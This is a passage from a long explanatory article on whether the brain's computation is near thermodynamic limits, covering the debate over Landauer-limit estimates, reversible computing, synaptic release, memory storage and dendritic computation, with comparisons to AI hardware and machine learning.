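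In a second estimate, Cannell calculated that a 2021 graphics chip used 10 to 100 times the practical minimum energy, and that the brain did a similar number of operations on about a thirtieth of the chip's power, 10 watts rather than 300. If both performed 10¹⁴ operations a second, the chip used 3 picojoules per operation and the brain 0.1. Newer chips such as the B300 have closed that gap on paper. The comparison also leaves out memory. Cannell estimated that fetching a brain-sized set of weights from separate memory chips 100 times a second would take 300 kilowatts.

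### The replies and the prize contest

In *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (2023), the LessWrong user DaemonicSigil objected that thermodynamics requires none of these minimums. A bit may need 1 electronvolt to stay reliable, but a suitable device could recover most of that energy when it erases the bit and lose only kT ln 2. Multiplication can also be digital. Multiplying two 8-bit numbers digitally erases at most the 16 bits of its inputs, which takes less than 0.32 electronvolts, compared with about 6,000 by DaemonicSigil's estimate for Cannell's analogue version.

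Moving a bit also has no minimum energy requirement. A hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy, and whoever stops it can recover the energy that set it moving.

Steven Byrnes, who has a doctorate in physics, examined the wiring premise in *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses* (2023). Ordinary transistors need about 500 millivolts to switch reliably, but a signal could travel down a wire at about 0.7 millivolts. Chips use the higher voltage for both because that makes them far easier to build. The energy lost in a wire grows with the square of the voltage, so wires lose up to a million times more energy than necessary. Tiny voltage converters or new kinds of switch could reduce the loss, though Byrnes doubts that manufacturers will manage it soon.

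Byrnes also considers the match between Cannell's prediction and real chips a coincidence, because standard circuit formulas give a similar figure for any wire that runs at a transistor's voltage. This is the more convincing account because it relies on well-tested equations that engineers use to design circuits.

Cannell answered that the claim had always concerned conventional, irreversible computers, which lose all of a bit's energy when they switch it. Brains and today's chips both work this way. Optical links avoid most of the loss in wires, but Cannell considers them too bulky for short connections inside a chip and thinks superconducting wires are even less practical. Cannell conceded that the essay should have said "limits for conventional computation". DaemonicSigil argued that a limit on conventional computation is a claim about engineering, which future inventions could overturn.

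The dispute led Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel to announce a contest in *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency* (2023). The prize pool grew, and in July 2023 Byrnes, DaemonicSigil, Ege Erdil and spxtr received $150 each. In one entry, spxtr calculated that an ordinary coaxial cable loses less energy than Cannell's tile model allows, which Cannell disputed. Gietelink Oldenziel, who judged the entries as a layman, awarded the prizes for new technical arguments and did not declare a winner of the debate. However, he went from being very sympathetic to Cannell to being much more sceptical, particularly of the tile model.

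### Why the estimates differ so much

One participant in the contest's discussion asked how a synapse could be near a limit when each signal moves thousands of ions and molecules that the cell must then pump back. Cannell replied that a synapse not only passes on a bit but also stores a weight, multiplies by it and updates it. Cannell estimated that a digital circuit would need 10,000 to 100,000 transistors or more to do the same.

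The choice of what to count makes an enormous difference. A synaptic event uses about 0.01 picojoules of ATP for signalling, which can be compared with three different minimums:

| What the event counts as | Minimum energy (joules) | Actual energy as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Erasing one bit | 3 × 10⁻²¹ | About 3 million |
| A digital 8-bit multiplication that erases both inputs | 5 × 10⁻²⁰ | About 200,000 |
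| An analogue multiplication with 100,000 ions at 0.1 electronvolts each | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁵ | About 6 |

The synapse uses the same energy in every row. It looks efficient in the last row because the minimum there already includes the 100,000 ions. The critics dispute, among other things, whether a synapse needs that many.

Levy and Calvert find a much larger gap, a factor of about 10⁸, because they count the information that a whole neuron computes. The first version of their audit put cortical computation at 0.2 watts and a little over 7 bits per neuron per second. For the cortex's roughly 19 billion neurons, that works out to about 1.5 picojoules per bit, or 500 million times the Landauer limit. This method doesn't count the work of individual synapses separately. The later version, *Cerebral cortical communication overshadows computational energy-use*, predicts that a neuron needs 2,000 to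 2,500 synaptic transmissions to fire once, and all of their energy is counted towards the few bits that the neuron produces.

Levy, Berger and Fleidervish (2014) had earlier shown how a narrower definition of computation can shrink the gap. They also began with a neuron more than 10⁸ times above the limit, then classed 99.998% of its energy use as communication within the cell. They predicted that one aspect of the remaining computation runs close to the limit. Excluding the communication energy reduces the gap only 50,000-fold, which would still leave a factor of 2,000, so the rest of the reduction must come from redefining the computation itself.

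Ma and Guo (2026), in *Highly energy-efficient information-handling dynamics of the brain*, estimate that the brain's energy use is 1.26 times its Landauer limit. They simulated small groups of neurons, found that these settle into long repeating patterns of voltage, and used the number of possible patterns to estimate how much information the brain handles. Their estimate is 6.24 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, roughly 10 million times the number of bits per second that the whole brain would produce at Levy and Calvert's rate. This is weak evidence of efficiency, because their largest simulation had 15,600 neurons and a network that can produce a huge number of patterns doesn't necessarily use the differences between them.

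David Wolpert, who studies the thermodynamics of computation, expects the machinery that sends a bit along an axon to be very far from the limit, according to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020). But he finds that ribosomes, the molecular machines that build proteins, are very energy efficient. So some biological processes can get much closer to the limit than sending spikes seems to.

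### Computing without erasing

Landauer wondered whether a computer could avoid the limit by never deleting anything, but concluded that records of every step would soon fill its memory. In 1973 his IBM colleague Charles Bennett found a solution, known as reversible computing (Quanta Magazine, 2025). The computer runs a calculation forwards, saves the answer and then runs the calculation backwards, which undoes the intermediate steps and frees the memory they used without erasing anything.

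It could save energy long before chips approach the Landauer limit. Thornton (2026), in *RENESIS*, puts the switching energy of conventional chips at about a million times the limit. When the voltage on a wire rises, the circuit loses ½CV² as heat, where C is the wire's capacitance (how much charge it holds per volt) and V is the supply voltage. When the voltage falls again, the circuit throws away the stored charge too. An adiabatic circuit instead changes the voltage gradually and returns the charge to the power supply. Its loss per transition is

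E = (RC/t) × CV²,

where R is the resistance and t is the time the change takes. If t is 100 times RC, the loss is CV²/100, or 50 times less than in a conventional circuit. Going slower saves more, up to the point where leaking current cancels the gain. If the circuit erases a bit, it has no path for returning the charge and loses the full CV². That is why an adiabatic circuit benefits from reversible logic even when kT ln 2 is negligible.

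The main drawback of adiabatic circuits is that halving the energy roughly doubles the time they take. They also need a power supply whose voltage rises and falls in several phases, and most designs use about twice as many devices as conventional circuits. Thornton considers them unsuitable for general-purpose processors but promising for repetitive arithmetic, which is most of what AI chips do.

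During the 2023 debate, Cannell described the field of reversible computing as more or less one researcher, Michael Frank, and some graduate students. Frank has since helped the company Vaire build a reversible test chip called Ice River. In August 2025, the chip used about 30% less energy than a regular chip on the same computation, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*. The saving is small next to a millionfold gap, but it shows a working chip can recover some of its energy.

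### How much room silicon has left

If Cannell is right about conventional machines, a chip with the brain's layout would still need at least about a tenth of the energy the brain uses for the same operations. That would make the brain's efficiency hard to beat, but it wouldn't keep silicon from matching it. None of Cannell's premises gives ions an advantage over electrons, and Cannell expects better software and brain-like chips to eventually let AI run on about 10 watts. Cannell estimates that a brain-like machine running 1,000 times faster than a brain would need about 10 kilowatts.

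If the critics are right, silicon has much more room to improve its energy efficiency, but engineers may not be able to use it. *Physical principles for scalable neural recording* treats tens of kT per bit as ambitious but physically realistic for future devices. At 40 kT per bit, a device would use about 58 times the Landauer limit, which is less than one ten-thousandth of Thornton's figure for conventional chips. Manufacturers would still have to make billions of these devices cheaply and reliably.

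The limit also applies to the energy needed to erase each bit and doesn't determine how many bits a machine must erase to complete a task. Better software can therefore keep saving energy by erasing fewer bits, even if chips stop improving.

A large energy gap might not matter much for office work. One participant in the contest's discussion pointed out that a machine with a person's abilities could use 1,000 times the brain's power, or 20 kilowatts, and its electricity would still cost less than the minimum wage. At 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, it would cost $3 an hour. Cannell largely agreed, but noted that energy efficiency matters far more for robots.

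## Chemical signalling and memory at the synapse

A synapse uses chemicals to do all the jobs that Cannell listed, from storing a weight to updating it. This makes it slower and less reliable than a transistor. The same chemicals also give it several kinds of memory, which last from milliseconds to years. Software has at least a rough equivalent for most of these kinds of memory.

### From spike to receptor

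When a spike reaches the end of an axon, the change in voltage opens channels that let calcium into the cell. Vesicles, membrane packets that each hold a few thousand transmitter molecules, sit close to these channels. Calcium binds to a protein on a vesicle and can make the vesicle fuse with the cell's outer membrane, releasing the transmitter into the narrow gap between the two neurons. The molecules drift across to receptors on the other side. At a typical excitatory synapse, these receptors open for a few milliseconds and let in sodium. The sending cell then takes back the vesicle's membrane and refills it, while neighbouring cells, mainly astrocytes, clear away leftover transmitter.

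All this machinery fits into very little space. *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity* (Bartol, Bromer and colleagues, 2015) reports 449 synapses and 31,377 vesicles in a block of rat hippocampus measuring 6 by 6 by 5 micrometres. About 3,400 of the vesicles lay close enough to the membrane to count as docked, or ready for release.

A chemical synapse is about a millisecond slower than an electrical one, and chemical signalling accounts for a large share of the brain's energy use. But it lets a neuron inhibit its targets as well as excite them, and the cells can adjust the connection in several ways, including changing the number of receptors or the chance that a vesicle fuses.

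### Why release often fails

Vesicle fusion is probabilistic. A synapse has few calcium channels and few docked vesicles, so a spike often releases nothing. Even connections with as many as 10 release sites release nothing about 30 to 40% of the time, according to data cited in *Presynaptic stochasticity improves energy efficiency and helps alleviate the stability-plasticity dilemma* (Schug, Benzing and Steger, 2021).

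A failed release saves the energy needed to reverse the currents in the receiving cells, which is more than the neuron has already used to send the spike down the axon. Lennie assumed that half of releases fail. If none did, each spike would use roughly one and a half times as much energy. The receiving neuron loses only a little precision, because it adds up many inputs. If 100 synapses each release half the time, the total is 50 releases, give or take 5.

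Schug and colleagues tested whether failures help a whole network. They built an artificial network with two hidden layers of 200 units and trained it to recognise handwritten digits. Each connection had a strength m and a release probability p, so its weight was

w = m with probability p, and 0 otherwise.

Training adjusted each connection's average strength, pm, in the usual way. It also raised p by 0.07 when the error was sensitive enough to that connection and otherwise lowered it by 0.07, with a floor of 0.25. The researchers used average strength as a stand-in for energy, since stronger synapses pass more current, and measured how much information the output carried about the digit.

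The network with adjustable probabilities got considerably more information per unit of energy than an ordinary network. A network whose connections all failed at the same fixed rate did worse than the ordinary one, probably because it needed stronger connections to overcome the noise. The saving therefore came from learning which connections mattered and spending energy on those, not from randomness itself. After training, only a few connections had a high p. When the researchers removed connections one by one, starting with the lowest p, the network stayed accurate for longer than when they removed them in random order.

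The same release probabilities helped the network keep old memories. Schug and colleagues multiplied each connection's learning rate by 1 − p, so that a connection with p = 0.9 changed at a tenth of the normal rate, and froze p once it passed a threshold. They then trained the network to tell odd digits from even ones in five successive tasks, first with 0 and 1, then with 2 and 3, and so on. It remembered the early tasks better than an ordinary network. It also did better on this test than elastic weight consolidation, a well-known method that protects important weights, but on other tests this advantage was smaller or absent. Fixing the release probability at 0.5 while still protecting the important connections lowered accuracy by 1.4 percentage points on the digit pairs and 5.6 on a test with scrambled images. This suggests that the uneven pattern of release helps in addition to the protection,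 perhaps because different tasks then overlap less.

The networks were small, the images were easy, and nobody measured energy use in joules. However, Schug and colleagues found some biological support when they reanalysed recordings from rat visual cortex, where synapses with a higher release probability changed less during learning.

Programmers already use random failure in dropout, which switches off random units during training to keep a network from relying too much on any of them. Dropout normally uses one probability for a whole layer and stops when training ends, whereas each synapse has its own failure probability and keeps failing throughout life. The energy saving also disappears in software, because zeros save little energy on a standard chip and generating the random numbers uses some.

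### Memories that last for seconds

A synapse's response also depends on its recent activity. In short-term facilitation, calcium that lingers in the axon's ending after a spike makes release more likely if another spike follows soon. Short-term depression, the opposite effect, occurs when a burst of spikes uses up vesicles faster than the cell can replace them. Bartol and colleagues note that synapses with a low release probability tend to facilitate strongly, while those with a high release probability depress quickly.

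A simple model shows what depression can do. Let x be the fraction of vesicles that are ready, u the fraction of those that each spike uses, r the number of spikes per second and τ the recovery time. Then

dx/dt = (1 − x)/τ − urx,

and at a constant firing rate x settles at 1/(1 + urτ). Suppose u = 0.5 and τ = 0.8 seconds. At 10 spikes a second, x settles at 0.2, and the synapse releases urx = 1 unit of transmitter per second. If the rate doubles, release immediately jumps to 2 units, but within a few tenths of a second it falls to about 1.1 as vesicles run low. The synapse responds strongly to the change and only weakly to the new level. When the burst ends, the shortage of vesicles persists for about a second, as a brief record of recent activity.

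The closest match in machine learning is a fast weight, a connection strength that changes while the network is running. A simplified form of attention, the operation a transformer uses to look up earlier words, gives exactly the same results as a network that strengthens its fast weights after every word. Full attention is far more powerful than a depressed synapse because it can retrieve one particular word from thousands of words back, but the model has to reread its stored data each time it writes a new word. A synapse's trace needs no extra storage or fetching, but it fades within seconds and blends recent signals together.

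In *Purin*, Liu, Luo and Grecos (2026) added a version of short-term plasticity to three older image-recognition networks. They multiplied the output of each unit, or of each group of units that share weights, by two extra numbers, an output weight set during training and a short-term factor. The short-term factor starts at 1, shifts slightly with each image according to the unit's activity, drifts back towards 1 and stays between 0.8 and 1.2.

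Purin leaves out dropout and batch normalisation (a standard technique that keeps activity in a steady range). For a fair comparison, Liu and colleagues also trained matched networks without either. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories.

| Network | Matched network | Output weights added | Short-term factor also added (Purin) | Original network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
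| AlexNet | 42.1% | 44.5% | 45.9% | 48.9% |
| VGG11 | 33.3% | 38.1% | 39.8% | 32.4% |
| GoogLeNet | 39.3% | 47.7% | 52.9% | 55.1% |

The short-term factor added 1.4 to 5.1 points here. On three other image sets, its effect ranged from a loss of 0.7 points to a gain of 2.8, and was often no larger than the variation between repeated runs. The output weights, which involve no short-term memory, usually helped more than the short-term factor did. The original networks, with their standard techniques, still beat Purin in 5 of 12 comparisons.

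The gains probably did not come from memory either. The images were unrelated, so earlier ones gave no information about later ones. When Liu and colleagues showed a trained network the same 100 images in different orders, its scores for a final test image changed by less than 0.0002. The factor may have just made training work better. Video or speech would be a fairer test, because each second helps to predict the next.

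### Signals that bypass the wiring

Neurons also release neuromodulators such as dopamine and serotonin, and neuropeptides, which are short chains of amino acids. These can drift beyond the synapse through the fluid between cells and affect any neuron with the right receptor. They usually act by setting off reactions inside the cell that change how easily it fires or how readily its synapses change, rather than by opening a channel directly.

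The best evidence of what this adds comes from *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long with 302 neurons. Biologists have mapped its wiring almost completely, so they can check how well the map predicts the way signals travel. Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) made this check in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, using worms whose neurons respond to light and glow when active. They stimulated one neuron at a time, every 30 seconds, and watched the other neurons in the head. Across 113 worms, they tested 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of all possible pairs in the head. In 1,310 pairs (6%), stimulating one neuron reliably changed the activity of the other, either directly or through intermediate cells.

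The researchers then simulated the same experiment from the wiring diagram. Pairs of neurons with large predicted responses tended to have larger real ones, but the predictions were worse than guessing the average response for every pair. Some neurons responded strongly to others with almost no wired path between them, and many directly wired pairs showed no response. Adjusting the strength and sign of every wired connection to fit the data improved the predictions, but they remained poor.

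To see how much drifting chemicals contribute to signalling, Randi and colleagues repeated the measurements in 18 mutant worms that can't properly release neuropeptides and some neuromodulators. The mutants had fewer functional connections, and these matched the wiring diagram somewhat better. One neuron, RID, has only a few weak outgoing synapses, yet in normal worms it strongly activated three types of neuron that the simulation predicted would not respond. In the mutants, those responses shrank or vanished. The team found 53 pairs of neurons that seem to communicate only through drifting chemicals, some within a second, and considers 53 a minimum.

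So the wiring diagram misses real signals, but chemicals that spread beyond the synapse explain only part of the mismatch between the diagram and the measured signals. The diagram also leaves out how strong many synapses are and whether they excite or inhibit. The worms were immobilised and less active than normal ones, which may also have changed their signalling.

The result may not carry over to large brains. Randi and colleagues point out that diffusion suits a tiny animal. Diffusion time grows with the square of the distance, so a peptide that covers 10 micrometres in 0.2 seconds would need more than half an hour to cover a millimetre. Mammals partly avoid the problem with long, branching axons that release neuromodulators close to their targets.

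Software can imitate this kind of signal by gating, in which one number scales the activity of many units:

h = σ(g(Σ wᵢxᵢ + b)), with g = 1 + Σ sₖcₖ.

Here cₖ is the level of chemical k, and sₖ is the unit's sensitivity to it, which represents the unit's receptors. For the layer of 10,000 units and 100 million weights described earlier, 50 chemicals would need 500,000 sensitivities, which adds only 0.5% to the stored numbers. Broadcasting takes little compute in software because the program can apply the same number everywhere without extra wiring.

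Neuromodulators also affect learning. In many models, a synapse changes in proportion to the activity on both sides multiplied by the level of a neuromodulator, so it changes little unless something important happens. Adjustable learning rates play a similar role in software. Most training programs adjust them according to a schedule or the size of recent errors, whereas dopamine can signal that a reward was better than expected. Software usually lacks a good rule for when to learn, but it could have one without any chemistry.

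### How many bits a synapse holds

Longer-lasting memories need longer-lasting changes at the synapse. When a synapse strengthens, its spine usually grows and gains receptors. Spine size is therefore a rough measure of strength, and the number of sizes a cell can reliably distinguish limits how much a synapse can store.

Bartol and colleagues estimated this number with a natural experiment. Occasionally, one axon forms two synapses on the same dendrite. Both receive the same spikes and sit on the same cell, so they should have learned the same thing, and any difference in size shows how imprecise the process is. In 17 such pairs from three rats, the spine heads were nearly identical. The standard deviation within a pair was typically 8.3% of the mean, while the sizes of all the spines spanned a factor of 60. If neighbouring sizes have to differ enough for an ideal observer to tell them apart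 69% of the time, each must be about 17% larger than the last. The number of sizes is then

log 60 / log 1.17 ≈ 26,

or 4.7 bits, since 2⁴·⁷ ≈ 26.

Later estimates are similar or lower. Samavat, Bartol and colleagues (2024), in *Synaptic Information Storage Capacity Measured With Information Theory*, reanalysed the same tissue by sorting the spines into bins that don't overlap. They found 24 sizes, give or take about 5, and 4.1 to 4.6 bits per synapse. Karbowski and Urban (2023), in *Information encoded in volumes and areas of dendritic spines is nearly maximal*, used data from several mammals and a different estimate of the noise. They got 2 to 3 bits for a spine's volume or surface area and 4 to 5 bits for its length. But length probably doesn't store the memory, because the spine necks in Bartol and colleagues' matched pairs often had quite different lengths.

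A single spike can't reveal a strength this precisely, because release is so unreliable. If a synapse releases with probability p, averaging the result to within 8.3% takes

n = (1 − p)/(p × 0.083²)

spikes. That is about 145 when p = 0.5 and 1,306 when p = 0.1. At one spike a second, the synapse with p = 0.1 would need almost 22 minutes. Bartol and colleagues suggest that enzymes in the spine do this averaging, since one of them, CaMKII, adds up calcium signals over minutes to hours. The brain can read the result faster by combining many synapses.

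At 2 to 4.7 bits each, 10¹⁴ synapses could hold 25 to 59 terabytes. An AI model with a trillion 4-bit weights takes up half a terabyte. The brain's advantage is in the number of connections, since chips already work with 4-bit weights. Flash memory stores data more densely than synapses do. Bartol and colleagues' block of tissue works out to about 12 gigabits per cubic millimetre. Flash chips hold more than 10 gigabits per square millimetre and are usually less than a tenth of a millimetre thick, so they store more than 100 gigabits in the same volume. But a synapse also computes with the values it stores, which a flash chip can't do.

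### Storing new memories without losing old ones

When synapses have a limited number of strengths, each new memory changes some of the synapses that hold old ones, so old memories gradually fade. A large hard drive doesn't have this problem. Synapses that change less easily keep each memory longer, but they learn more slowly and the memory is faint from the start.

A simple calculation shows how severe this is. Suppose that N synapses each have two strengths, and that each new memory resets a random fraction q of them. After t more memories, the signal from the original one, compared with the background noise, is roughly

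S = q√N × (1 − q)ᵗ.

The memory is lost once S falls below about 1. With a million synapses and q = 0.5, it starts at S = 500 but survives the storage of only 9 more memories. Memories last longest when q is about 0.0027. Each then survives the storage of about 370 more, but starts at only S = 2.7. The longest possible lifetime grows with the square root of the number of synapses, so 100 times as many synapses make memories last only 10 times as long.

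In 2016 Marcus Benna and Stefano Fusi proposed a way round this. In their model, each synapse contains a chain of chemical states that change at different speeds. They compare it to a row of beakers joined by tubes, in which the level in the first beaker is the synapse's visible strength. Each beaker is larger than the last, and each tube is narrower. Learning pours liquid into the first beaker or takes some out, and the liquid then slowly evens out along the row:

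Cₖ duₖ/dt = gₖ₋₁(uₖ₋₁ − uₖ) − gₖ(uₖ − uₖ₊₁),

where uₖ is the level in beaker k, Cₖ is its size and gₖ is the width of the tube to the next one. If the beakers double in size and the tubes halve in width at each step, each beaker responds about four times more slowly than the one before.

A recent change shows clearly in the level of the first beaker. New memories soon disturb that level, but the larger beakers have already absorbed some of the old change and slowly return it, so a memory fades in proportion to 1/√t instead of exponentially. Ignoring constants, S is then about √(N/t), which falls to 1 only when t is close to N. For a million synapses, the lifetime rises from hundreds of memories towards a million, and the memories also start out strong. Ten beakers are enough to cover this range, because 4¹⁰ is about a million.

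Real synapses have processes at many speeds, from receptors moving within minutes to new proteins being made over hours, but nobody has shown that these processes form a chain with the right proportions. The calculation assumes that memories are random and unrelated, whereas real ones have much in common, and it counts a memory as surviving even when only an ideal observer could detect it. The starting problem may also be milder than it looks. Barrett and van Rossum (2008), in *Optimal Learning Rules for Discrete Synapses*, calculated that for realistic numbers of synapses per neuron, synapses with a few fixed strengths can store about as much as synapses whose strengths vary continuously.

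Software can copy the chain in Benna and Fusi's model directly, but it must store ten numbers per weight instead of one. Schug and colleagues cite work in which the model helped with learning over long periods. Training programs often store two extra numbers per weight already, but they use them to choose the size of the next step, not to protect old knowledge. Developers also have an easier solution that brains lack, which is to save the old weights or to keep the old data and train on it again.

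Another way to reduce the damage is to involve fewer synapses in each memory. Auer, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Population sparseness determines strength of Hebbian plasticity for maximal memory lifetime*, note that linking two groups of neurons affects a fraction f² of the synapses between them, where f is the share of neurons that are active. If half are active, that is a quarter of the synapses, but if 1% are active, it is one in 10,000. In their simulations, networks with sparser activity could change their synapses more strongly at each event without losing memories sooner. Activity is sparse in the hippocampus, which is also where learning can be fastest.

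### Learning from a single event

In behavioural timescale plasticity, a strong input to the far dendrites of a hippocampal cell sets off a plateau potential, a surge of voltage and calcium that lasts much longer than a spike. The plateau strengthens synapses that were active within several seconds of it, even if they didn't help to cause it. One plateau can be enough to turn a silent neuron into a place cell, which fires whenever the animal reaches a particular spot. In the textbook account of plasticity, a synapse strengthens when the sending neuron fires within tens of milliseconds before the receiving one. That pairing usually has to happen many times, which makes the process too slow to explain how an animal remembers a place where it found food once.

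The plateau also strengthens inputs that arrived in the seconds before it, so the cell afterwards tends to fire a little before the animal reaches the original spot. This could be useful because the earlier firing predicts what is coming.

In *Formation of an expanding memory representation in the hippocampus*, Vaidya, Li and colleagues (2025) followed 2,511 hippocampal neurons for a week while 10 mice learned where to find sugar water on a treadmill. New place cells often appeared abruptly after a large calcium signal, with the expected backward shift. About 35% of the first day's place cells were active at the same spot on the second day, and only 6% were active there on all seven days. But cells that had lasted for a few days became more likely to return, and they gradually made up most of the map. The larger their share of the map, the better the mice knew where to lick for the reward.

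Even these stable cells seemed to relearn their place each day. At the start of a session they responded weakly, and only about half met the criteria for a place cell. After another apparent plateau, their average response was two and a half times as strong. Vaidya and colleagues conclude that the hippocampus mainly stores a greater readiness to form the same memory again, and relies less on keeping a large set of synapses fixed. They inferred the plateaus from calcium signals rather than recording voltage directly, though they tested the method separately.

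A language model can also learn from one example, but it does so without changing its weights. If a prompt mentions someone's name once, attention can retrieve it thousands of words later. This is faster and more exact than a plateau potential, but the model loses the name when the conversation ends unless other software saves it. A programmer could instead change the weights in a single large step, controlled by a gate that opens only for important events. In an ordinary network, that would tend to damage other knowledge, because each weight is used in many tasks. Copying the hippocampus would therefore require sparse activity as well as a fast learning rule.

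### Could memories lie inside the cell?

Most neuroscientists think the brain stores memories mainly in the pattern and strength of its synapses. The cognitive scientist Randy Gallistel disagrees. A rat can learn that food arrives 20 seconds after a tone, and Gallistel argues that its brain must store that interval as a number it can use in later calculations. A synapse's strength would be a poor record of the interval, because it also depends on how often the tone sounded and how good the food was. Gallistel proposes that neurons store such numbers in molecules inside the cell, much as a computer stores them in memory.

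Molecules have the capacity to store as much information as a neuron's synapses. RNA has four kinds of building block, so each block can store 2 bits, and a strand of 1,000 blocks could hold 2,000 bits. At 4.7 bits each, a neuron's 10,000 synapses hold 47,000 bits, which would fit into 24 such strands.

Some experiments fit the idea. In 2014 researchers at Lund University trained single cells in the cerebellum of ferrets by stimulating their inputs directly. The cells learned to pause after a particular delay, even though the input carried no information about time. In 2018 David Glanzman's group at the University of California, Los Angeles, took RNA from sea slugs that had received electric shocks and injected it into untrained slugs, which then reacted more strongly to touch. *Reductionism in Engram Neuroscience* (Mace, O'Sullivan and Wilson, 2026) discusses other experiments in which researchers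 brought memories back after the synapses that were supposed to hold them had weakened.

Each result has another possible explanation. The ferret cells might measure time with ordinary chemical reactions, without storing a number in a readable code. Greater sensitivity to touch is a general change, and the injected RNA may have made the slugs' neurons more excitable without carrying any particular memory. Memories that return after synapses weaken may survive in the pattern of connections between cells. Schug and colleagues also cite direct evidence that an animal has to keep the relevant synapses to keep a memory, including an experiment in which researchers used light to shrink recently enlarged spines in mice.

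The main thing missing is a mechanism. A cell would need to translate a pattern of spikes into a molecule's structure, then later find the right molecule and turn its structure back into spikes quickly enough to guide behaviour. Mace and colleagues note that nobody has demonstrated such a mechanism.

In *The molecular memory code and synaptic plasticity* (2022), Samuel Gershman proposes that molecules inside the cell store a model of how the world works, including, for example, how soon food usually follows a tone. Synapses would store what the brain needs to interpret its current situation quickly. This would explain why a memory might outlast changes to particular synapses, but it still depends on a mechanism that hasn't been identified.

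If Gallistel is right, estimates of the brain's storage capacity based on synapses could be far too low, and simulations that include only synapses would leave out something essential. But the brain would also be more like an ordinary computer. Silicon computers are already very good at writing a number to an address and reading it back exactly, and many AI systems use this ability when they save notes to a file or look up facts in a database.

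## Computation in dendrites

The point neuron adds up its weighted inputs. In a real neuron, a dendritic branch can amplify some combinations of inputs and largely ignore others, so one cell can perform a computation that would take several point neurons. Researchers disagree about whether this makes whole networks more capable or mainly reduces the wiring they need.

### How a branch amplifies its inputs

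Dendrites behave partly like plain cables, in which a signal gets weaker and slower as it travels. But *A dendrite is a dendrite is a dendrite?* (Stingl, Draguhn and Both, 2024) describes how ion channels along the branches can boost the signal on its way to the cell body. Many of these channels open only when the local voltage is high enough, and the current they let in raises the voltage further.

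NMDA receptors matter most here. They respond to glutamate, the brain's main excitatory transmitter, but at resting voltage a magnesium ion blocks the pore. AMPA receptors, which also respond to glutamate, have no such block. When several neighbouring synapses are active together, current through their AMPA receptors raises the voltage, which drives out the magnesium and lets the NMDA receptors pass current too. Li, Sun and Zang (2026), in *Neuronal XOR computation requires temporally activated synaptic information*, use a standard formula for the unblocked fraction at a voltage of V millivolts:

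G = 1/(1 + 0.28e^(−0.077V)).

This is about 3% at −60 millivolts, 14% at −40 and 26% at −30. Each rise in voltage lets in more current, which raises the voltage again. Past a threshold, this feedback produces an NMDA spike. *Local processors* (Hu, Glatz and Palmer, 2026) reports that the spike lasts 50 to 100 milliseconds and spreads only about 30 micrometres along the branch. Sodium channels produce dendritic spikes that also stay local but last only milliseconds. Calcium channels can produce a much larger event, which lasts up to hundreds of milliseconds, spreads widely and makes the whole neuron fire a burst.

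The position of a synapse therefore matters, since two inputs can set off a spike if they arrive on the same branch but may simply add up if they arrive on different ones. Order can matter too, because some branches respond much more strongly when neighbouring synapses fire in quick succession from the tip towards the cell body.

A simple model of such a neuron gives each of its K branches a separate nonlinear function and then adds up the results:

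dⱼ = σ(wⱼ·x + bⱼ), h = d₁ + d₂ + … + d_K.

Here wⱼ·x is the weighted sum of the inputs to branch j. Suppose inputs 1 and 2 go to one branch, inputs 3 and 4 go to another, and each branch outputs the number of its active inputs minus 1, or zero if that is negative. Activating inputs 1 and 2 produces a total output of 1, but activating inputs 1 and 3 produces 0. A point neuron with four equal weights would respond the same way to both pairs.

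### The exclusive-or problem

Exclusive-or (XOR) is the standard example of a function a point neuron can't compute. To compute it, a neuron has to respond when exactly one of two inputs is active and stay silent otherwise.

Suppose a point neuron responds whenever w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is positive. To stay silent without input, it needs b to be zero or negative. To respond to each input alone, it needs both w₁ + b and w₂ + b to be positive. Adding these two gives

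w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0.

Since b isn't positive, w₁ + w₂ + b must be positive as well. The neuron therefore also responds when both inputs are active, whatever weights it has.

A neuron with two branches can solve the problem if each input excites one branch and inhibits the other. Let d₁ = σ(x₁ − x₂) and d₂ = σ(x₂ − x₁), where σ returns its input if positive and zero otherwise.

| x₁ | x₂ | d₁ | d₂ | Output h |
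|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Three point neurons can do the same if two of them replace the branches and the third adds their outputs. The dendrites fit a small network into one cell, but they don't make any new function possible.

XOR also becomes easy if σ rises and then falls again, so that one input triggers a response and two together suppress it. *Dendritic action potentials and computation in human layer 2/3 cortical neurons* (Gidon et al., 2020) reports a response of this shape in pyramidal cells, the cortex's main excitatory type, in slices of brain that surgeons had removed from patients with epilepsy. *Are Human Dendrites Different?* (Fişek and Häusser, 2020) describes these recordings as among the first from dendrites of the human neocortex. According to *Active Dendrites and Local Field Potentials*,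 tissue from tumour patients gave the same result, which makes it less likely that epilepsy was the cause.

The dendrites' calcium spikes were largest when the stimulus just reached the threshold, and shrank as the stimulus became stronger. In the equation that Li and colleagues took from Gidon et al., the current that produces the spike falls to 37% of its maximum when the dendrite is about 12 millivolts above threshold.

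The demonstration of XOR comes from a computer model, although the shrinking spikes in that model were observed in real neurons. Li and colleagues tested how robust the result is by simulating human neurons with two groups of synapses that fired at random times. Either group alone made the neuron fire, but both together held its voltage so high that it couldn't. The full XOR pattern appeared in at least 18 of every 20 runs. When all the synapses fired at once, however, the voltage fell back too soon and the neuron no longer performed XOR.

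Nobody has yet confirmed this blocking mechanism in living neurons. Matthew Larkum, who worked on the human recordings, said in a news report republished by ECN Berlin that scientists know almost nothing about these dendrites in other species and lack data from a fully active brain.

### Fitting a deep network to one neuron

XOR is only one function. In *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks* (2020), Beniaguev, Segev and London measured the complexity of a whole neuron by looking for the smallest artificial network that could copy it. They used a detailed simulation of a pyramidal cell from layer 5 of a rat's cortex that included 12 kinds of ion channel. They sent random spikes to synapses all over its dendrites and recorded the output. Then they trained networks of various sizes on the recent inputs to predict the voltage at the cell body and whether the cell would fire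 in each millisecond.

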